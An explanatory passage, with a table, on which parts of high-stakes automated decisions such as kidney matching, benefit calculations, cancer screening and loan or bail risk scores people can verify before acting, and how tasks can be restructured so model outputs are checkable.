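People can check a high-stakes decision this way only if they can define a correct answer precisely and have the information needed to check it before anyone acts. The table applies these conditions to several decisions.

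| Decision | What people can check before acting | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Matching kidney donors with patients | Medical test results for each pair, and that no donor appears twice | Whether the transplants will succeed |
| Calculating a benefit payment | Whether each step follows the published rules | Whether every relevant fact is on file |
| Reporting a possible cancer on a scan | Whether a biopsy finds cancer | Whether the cancer would ever have caused harm |
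| Reporting that a scan is clear | Very little, without further tests | Whether a cancer has gone unseen |
| Refusing a loan or bail because of predicted risk | Whether the recorded facts are correct | Whether the person would have repaid or stayed out of trouble |

The same network can therefore produce one answer that is easy to check and another that is not. A biopsy can test a cancer warning before treatment begins, but a mistaken all-clear may not come to light for months, which is why MASAI had to follow women for two years. Risk estimates are even harder to check. If a lender puts an applicant's risk of default at 18%, neither repayment nor default would show that the figure was wrong. Even the certificate from CORELS proves only that a rule list fits past records as well as any list of its kind, not that its prediction about the next defendant is right.

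Organisations can sometimes change a task so that more of it can be checked. For example, a benefits office could have a model find the relevant documents and cite the rule that applies to each, instead of asking it whether a family qualifies. An official, or a simple program, could then confirm each step without knowing how the model found the documents. The official would still not notice a document the model had missed.
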